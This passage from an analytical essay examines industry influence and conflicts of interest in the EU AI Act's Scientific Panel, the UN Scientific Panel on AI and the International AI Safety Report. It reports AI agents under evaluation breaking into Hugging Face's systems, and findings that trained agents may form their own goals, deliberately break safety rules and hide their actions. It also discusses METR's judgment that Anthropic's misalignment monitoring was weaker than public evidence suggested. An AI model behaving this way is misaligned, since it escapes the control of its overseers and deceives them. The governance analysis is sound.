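The Panel seems to have helped with the AI Office's own requests instead of using the formal procedure, in which a rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the members. This was probably quicker, but the formal procedure exists to give a rapporteur and contributors access to the answers. The Commission did not say whether any Panel members would read OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers.

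The companies may also have grounds to resist. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it does not, the Panel would have the weakest rights to information about unreleased models, which outsiders already know the least about.

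A truthful answer may still be hard to verify, and a fine deters lying only if someone might discover the lie. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the Act's most demanding rules depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

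### The Forum's first two meetings

The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-based business analytics, represents commercial ones.

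Pairing the chairs makes it harder for either side to present its own position as the Forum's. It also means a company other than the large US developers leads the commercial side. This probably helps the Forum's legitimacy with smaller businesses but does little to inform the Forum, since an analytics firm has no inside knowledge of a frontier model. The labels also describe what kind of organisation a member comes from, but not who funds it.

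The AI Office proposed the topics on which it wanted advice. Forum members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, as well as the Forum's future work. Companions overlap with manipulation and agents with loss of control, two subjects on which the Panel has begun to plan work. Businesses that use agents every day may notice failures that a developer's tests missed, and consumer groups may hear from people harmed by a companion. The Forum could therefore tell the Panel something new even if no large developer volunteered anything.

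So far, contact between the two bodies has been mostly introductory. The Panel's chair and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, attended the November meeting to explain their work. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera both spoke to the AI Board, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Commission's accounts record that both meetings explored "synergies", but they don't mention any evidence passing from the Forum to the Panel. EFSA's forum, which is older and better established, also has no clear record of changing a scientific opinion.

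### Drafting the Code of Practice

Developers had closer contact with the people who wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Drafting began in September 2024, long before the Forum existed. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, and about 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and academia commented on it. According to the European Commission, participants could comment during working group meetings or in writing within the following two weeks.

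Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first for 23 October 2024, explaining that the Code would apply mainly to developers. This is a reasonable argument for consulting them closely. The Code deals largely with risk management, and developers know better than anyone whether a proposed safety measure would work in practice.

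Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this access was privileged. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarises their investigation, which found that fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had taken part in the developers' workshops. In other workshops, civil society groups, publishers and small businesses could mostly only vote for questions and comments online with emojis.

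A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for developers. The Commission would have been more convincing if it had openly defended the separate workshops and offered civil society groups similar time with the chairs.

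In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) similarly complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access during the last stage of drafting. The two campaign groups also alleged that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, and they planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman (Euronews, 2025). Support staff who summarise comments or prepare text can have as much influence as chairs.

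It is much harder to tell whether the extra access changed the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that a later draft made assessing several risks voluntary, and that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the consultations in protest at industry's influence. Lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared that the Commission was giving way to company lobbying and pressure from the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025).

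The sequence fits the campaigners' account, but the chairs may have had their own reasons for narrowing the text. Some critics thought the drafts required too much. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) warned that the Code threatened to undermine the Act by going beyond it. If that was right, some of the companies' objections deserved to succeed. The Commission could publish each request from the developers' workshops with the chairs' reply, to separate good objections from mere pressure.

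The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among its signatories, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. In February 2026, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempted developers from some of the Act's requirements to record energy use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

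The Code could also affect what the Panel studies. The final version requires developers of the most powerful models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In November 2026 the Panel discussed its first work on the same four risks, along with evaluation methods and wider "socio-technical" risks. Developers will produce more evidence on the risks they must assess, so the Panel will have more to read about those than about others, such as discrimination.

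The overlap may be innocent, since many researchers consider those four risks the most serious. The call for experts also mentioned discrimination and fundamental rights, and the AI Office has invited members to suggest topics. But if lobbying helped shorten the Code's list, it influenced the Panel's evidence more than a year before the Panel had any members. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts this kind of shift.

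### The Signatory Taskforce and the industry envoy

Companies that signed the Code also meet the AI Office through a Signatory Taskforce. By early December 2026, the Taskforce had met four times and the Forum twice, possibly because the Code existed for months before the Forum did. The Taskforce's fourth meeting covered the Code's chapters on safety and security and on copyright. A large developer that wants to discuss safety testing can therefore do so in a smaller, more specialised group than the 174-member Forum.

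The Taskforce concerns how companies apply the Code, so restricting it to signatories is acceptable. But the AI Office is also part of the Panel's secretariat and decides whether the Panel can have company documents. If its staff hear regularly from developers that a certain test is impractical or a certain document too sensitive, they may come to share that view before a rapporteur asks for anything. The AI Office could reduce this risk by letting the Panel's chair attend as an observer and by publishing the papers that companies submit.

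Industry gained another contact in June 2026, when the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports that critics objected because Siemens had helped roll back parts of the AI Act only weeks earlier. Snabe's task is to encourage the use of AI in industry. He has no role on the Panel, but he presented his work to the AI Board at the same November meeting as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera, so governments hear from him as well as from the Panel.

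### Six months of operation

The EU found 60 qualified experts willing to serve under a ban on jobs and relevant contracts with AI companies. This weakens the argument that a panel must include current company employees to be competent. How independent the members are is still unclear, because the ban allows grants, recent past jobs and shares. Anyone can now count those ties in the published declarations, as campaigners did for EFSA's experts.

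The autumn requests also show that scientists without company ties can help decide what a regulator asks a developer. But the incidents were public and alarming, so the AI Office and the Panel wanted much the same information. A disagreement would be a harder test, for example if the Panel wanted documents about a model that had caused no scandal and the AI Office thought the request would upset a company or a foreign government.

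There is no evidence yet on whether the Panel's conclusions are biased. In late November it was still scoping its first projects, so it had no body of opinions to compare with companies' positions or with later events. It is also too early to judge whether developers will accept findings that hurt them or campaign groups will accept findings that clear a model.

Even good answers from OpenAI and Anthropic would be little evidence of the Forum's value, since the companies would be responding to a legal demand. Such evidence would have to come from cases in which the Forum's advice changed a Panel opinion. The AI Office could allow other comparisons by publishing yearly counts of the Panel's requests, refusals and closed alerts, which would reveal no trade secrets.

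## The UN AI panel and the International AI Safety Report

The EU keeps employees of AI companies off its Scientific Panel and gives them seats on a separate Forum. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less strict. Company employees serve on it as full members, and no industry council advises it. Independent experts decide the content of the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but companies can comment on drafts. Neither body has the EU's power to demand documents from a developer.

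### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets out the UN Panel's founding rules. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and so do not represent an employer or a government. They produce an annual report and can add thematic briefs. Their reports should help governments make policy without telling them which policy to choose, and must not cover military uses of AI. The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to see a developer's internal records or test a model.

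The Secretary-General recommends the UN panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The resolution does not exclude company employees, so two members could work for the same developer.

Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest in their nominations, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. During the negotiations, a UN draft from June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft, dated 24 June, made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives. The final text refers to interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", so candidates could probably leave out a tie that looks bad if they believe it doesn't affect them.

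The resolution also omits the steps that normally follow disclosure. It does not name anyone to review the declarations, define a disqualifying tie, require recusal or make the declarations public. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules, but the UN Panel has no plenary. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. They disagreed about how much influence governments should have, though most wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies.

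The Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the procedures they will administer. This avoids the kind of bargaining that has delayed the UN chemicals panel's rules, but it also lets members decide how strictly to police themselves. The table shows how the Panel's first report went through the six stages.

| Stage | Who decides | Where a company can take part |
|---|---|---|
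| Setting questions | The Panel, within the resolution's limits | Through employees who are members; at the Global Dialogue |
| Supplying evidence | Members gather existing research | By publishing research; in informal consultations, if the Panel asks |
| Reviewing drafts | Members | Through employees who are members |
| Writing | Seven working groups and a small editorial group | Through employees who are members |
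| Concluding | Members, by "broad consensus" | Through employees who are members |
| Approving | No outside body | None |

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created by the same resolution, is the Panel's closest equivalent to a separate forum for stakeholders. Governments, companies and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year, and the Panel presents its annual report to them. They respond to finished conclusions, whereas the Oxford proposal would have let an industry council comment on drafts. The Panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account, so stakeholders may influence what it studies next. But a two-day meeting open to every government gives an engineer little chance to explain why a test result is misleading.

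Industry has a larger presence on the AI for Good Global Commission, but resolution 79/325 gives the Commission no role in the Panel's work. The resolution's only link to AI for Good is that it scheduled the first Dialogue alongside the AI for Good summit, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, holds in Geneva. Companies on the Commission may well influence the UN's wider agenda, but they have no formal access to the Panel's drafts.

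### The members from industry

The open call drew more than 2,600 applications, according to the United Nations, so about one applicant in 65 won a seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Inquirer reports that a US official objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine, which abstained, saw a potential conflict of interest in the appointment of the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading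 state-owned bank.

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, but does not name them. The biographies in the UN Panel's *Panel Members* suggest they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford.

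Counting only US companies understates the panel's industry ties. Andrei Neznamov, the expert Ukraine objected to, is a managing director at Sberbank, which develops its own AI models. Román Orús co-founded the technology company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. With these two, at least six of the 40 members, or 15 percent, hold senior jobs at companies with a commercial interest in AI. Others have founded or run smaller firms. Morse and colleagues would have allowed a similar share of experts with such ties in their working groups, but would have kept all six off the committee that signed the conclusions.

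None of the 40 biographies mentions a current job at OpenAI or Anthropic. The Panel therefore has the disadvantages of industry ties without current inside knowledge of two of the most important developers. The knowledge its industry members do bring probably varies in value. Tadesse works on AI for governments and non-profits, so he may learn little about Microsoft's most advanced models. Nickel leads research on alignment, or making models behave as intended, and on the governance of frontier AI. He is better placed to help with the Panel's hardest questions, but Meta also has more at stake in the answers.

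### How the members work

Bengio, also one of the Panel's two co-chairs, described its methods to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). Members ranked the seven working groups and chose where to contribute. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group of volunteers made urgent editorial decisions, and its meetings were open to the whole Panel.

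If each member joined one group, the average group would have fewer than six people, so four company employees who chose the same group could form a majority. Open access to drafts is a good check on this because everyone else can object before the text is final.

Open access would, however, give developers good reason not to share confidential evidence with the Panel, such as unpublished test results, because employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft would see it. At the June meeting, the EU's representative wanted safeguards to stop organisations with ties to members from gaining access to the Panel's internal deliberations. The EU also asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, since many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

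On independence, the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the UN had selected members for a balance of disciplines, genders and regions, and that they served as individuals. She said they drafted collectively, so any of them could challenge wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a statement. She added that they would keep engaging with every region, especially developing countries.

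Collective drafting is a safeguard, but none of the four points covers what happens when a Meta employee helps assess Meta's models. Ressa did not mention any review of members' declarations or rule on recusal. Bengio said the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders, which could eventually become something like a forum.

### The preliminary report

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, and called it preliminary. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a UN Panel press release (2026). To meet the July deadline, members held more than 60 online meetings and spent three days together in Madrid.

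The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Only a handful of companies and other organisations have trained the leading models, and there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The report also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability. Developers would be unlikely to request these conclusions, so the industry members evidently did not prevent criticism.

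They may still have affected the wording, as may everyone else. Ressa told governments that reaching consensus among 40 people pushes a text towards the centre, and described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Where the report is cautious, readers therefore can't tell whose objections made it so.

A few passages concern members' own employers. A section on open-source AI names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat as examples of openly available models. Another lists Sberbank's AI Journey conference and the AI for Good summit as places where developers, governments and scientists already talk. These mentions may be fair, and the open-source section also warns that nobody can withdraw a model once it is public. But readers cannot tell whether Nickel, Barral or Neznamov helped write these passages or recused themselves.

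The UN has its own interest in the report, which calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Such a platform could be a good idea, and it would give the Panel a better-developed forum than the annual Dialogue. But nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments supported the report, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office that role.

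The UN has taken some care to limit its staff's influence. Those who helped with drafting answer to the Panel on substance and to United Nations University only on administrative matters. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

### The critique from Umeå

A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They stressed that they had found no evidence of capture, but objected that outsiders had no way to check for it.

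The UN Panel's report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. It does not give amounts or conditions, or distinguish cash from in-kind support. The amounts matter because Resolution 79/325 encourages the private sector to contribute. If an AI developer became a donor, readers could not tell whether it had paid for a few flights or most of the budget. The resolution also requires contributions to be public, though the Panel could argue that naming the donors is enough.

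The report also contains no declarations of interests from individual members. Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling them:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

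They recommend that the UN Panel publish its members' conflict-of-interest declarations in full, partly because the Panel's own report warns about concentrated power. They also want a standing committee and recusal rules, because publishing a conflict does not resolve it. That seems right, given experiments in which disclosure made advisers more biased. As of July 2026 the Panel, like the IPCC, kept declarations secret, but it had no publicly known equivalent of the IPCC's conflicts committee. Publishing them would not be unusually burdensome, since the European Commission already does so for its own AI panel.

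The report says the Panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, and Ressa had told governments that dissent would stay visible, but Tucker and colleagues found a "smoothed" consensus, with only a general notice that members need not endorse every point. The report does list subjects on which the evidence is weak or forecasts diverge, such as AI's effect on productivity, but it does not show how the members divided. The threshold for "broad consensus" is also unclear. If 34 members supported a sentence about the dangers of current models and the six from industry opposed it, nobody outside the Panel would know whether the sentence should stay in the report.

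Tucker and colleagues also point out that the report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". This criticism is partly fair, since the sources include OpenAI's own test of how well models do economically valuable work and Anthropic's technical report on its Mythos Preview model. But one of their examples, an estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks, comes from METR, which ran its own tests. METR needs developers' cooperation to study unreleased models, but that is a much weaker tie than a company has to a product it is testing itself.

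A body that can only synthesise existing research may have no better evidence to use, but it could at least state who produced each important result and whether independent researchers have repeated it.

The choice of subjects also drew criticism. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, in line with the research interests of some prominent Panel members. The report discusses children's safety, neglected languages and human rights at some length, so the imbalance may be smaller than they suggest. Still, the Panel could easily explain how it ranked its topics.

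Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who build them. He welcomes a later passage that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. A definition that hides those decisions would suit developers, whether or not anyone from industry wrote it.

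The Umeå researchers found it unclear whether states could filter the Panel's reports, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries. States have no formal power to do so, because no plenary approves the text. But governments have another source of power over the Panel, since the General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in its 2027 review of digital cooperation. Panel members who want it to continue have some reason not to offend too many governments before then.

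Tucker and colleagues have interests too. One of them, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses these interests in a few lines at the end. The July report discloses less about each Panel member.

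By early December 2026 the Panel did not appear to have replied publicly to the critique or published rules on conflicts of interest.

### The September brief and the Panel's donors

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UN Panel released a thematic brief on the incident on 21 September, very quickly for an international scientific body. According to the Panel's summary of its findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), stopping these agents did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents in general. The summary adds that the way developers train agents today can produce systems that form their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

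The brief is some evidence that industry members have not made the Panel timid. OpenAI has no employee on the Panel, and its rivals lose little when someone criticises its security. But Google and Meta also train AI agents, so a general warning about training methods affects them too. Microsoft, where Tadesse works, is a major investor in OpenAI. A public record of recusals would show whether he took part in the brief.

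A brief produced quickly can also overstate the danger. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York. The press release says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a stronger claim than saying that one serious incident exposed weaknesses in it.

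Unlike the EU's AI Office, the Panel could not demand OpenAI's records, so it depended on what AI companies and outside researchers had published or were willing to share.

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This does not show that the ties changed any finding. The direction of any bias is also uncertain, because a donor who once financed a developer may now want it to succeed, or may also fund research into its dangers. But a ban on company employees would not cover ties through donors. The UN would have been in a stronger position if it had published members' declarations before a journalist investigated them.

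### Who decides in the International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 initiated the International AI Safety Report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an expert advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing under Yoshua Bengio. The experts collectively had full discretion over the content.

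Companies take part as reviewers, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those that commented on the 2025 edition. A developer can point out that a draft misdescribes one of its safeguards, but the writers decide whether to change the text. The governments that nominated advisers do not vote on the text line by line, as governments do at the IPCC.

This arrangement usefully lets companies correct mistakes before publication, which the EU's Advisory Forum does not. It is also less risky than full membership of the UN Panel. The main danger is that reviewers persuade the writers to soften a finding without anyone else noticing. Publishing each company's comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, would let outsiders check for this.

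Leaving the content to independent experts makes the choice of chair important. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines Bengio's overlapping roles. The UK government announced in April 2025 that Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, would receive a £720,000 contract without competitive bidding. The first reason it gave was its "unique relationship" with him as the report's chair. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks who checks the combination.

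These ties are to a government, not a developer, and they don't show that Bengio's conclusions are wrong. But he does have a professional stake in the subject, because his non-profit, LawZero, is developing an alternative to today's AI agents, and the case for that alternative is stronger if experts conclude that current training methods are unsafe. He presumably founded LawZero because he already believed this, so the tie may be a result of his views. IARC would still ask a scientist in a similar position to declare the tie.

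Bengio's two chairmanships also make it harder to treat the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report as independent. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN Panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. When the two agree, their agreement partly reflects the same evidence and judgment. The panel could also repeat a mistake from the safety report to governments under the UN's name.

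### What METR learned from withheld evidence

The UN Panel and the safety report both rely mainly on published material. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what a reader of published material can miss. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic let METR see examples that it had left out of the public version.

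METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The withheld examples led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

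The withheld material therefore changed METR's view of one safeguard but did not reverse its conclusion about the overall risk. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and good monitoring becomes more important. A panel that read only the public version could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while trusting its monitoring too much.

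The missing examples made Anthropic look better than it was in this respect, as the economic theory of selective disclosure predicts. But the company may have had a legitimate reason to withhold them, since details of a monitoring system's failures could help someone evade it. One case cannot show how often public reports are more flattering than the full evidence.

Neither excluding company employees from a panel nor admitting employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft would have revealed the examples. The UN Panel could ask a few members without company ties to read such material in confidence, or use METR's published judgment, but a developer could still refuse access in either case.
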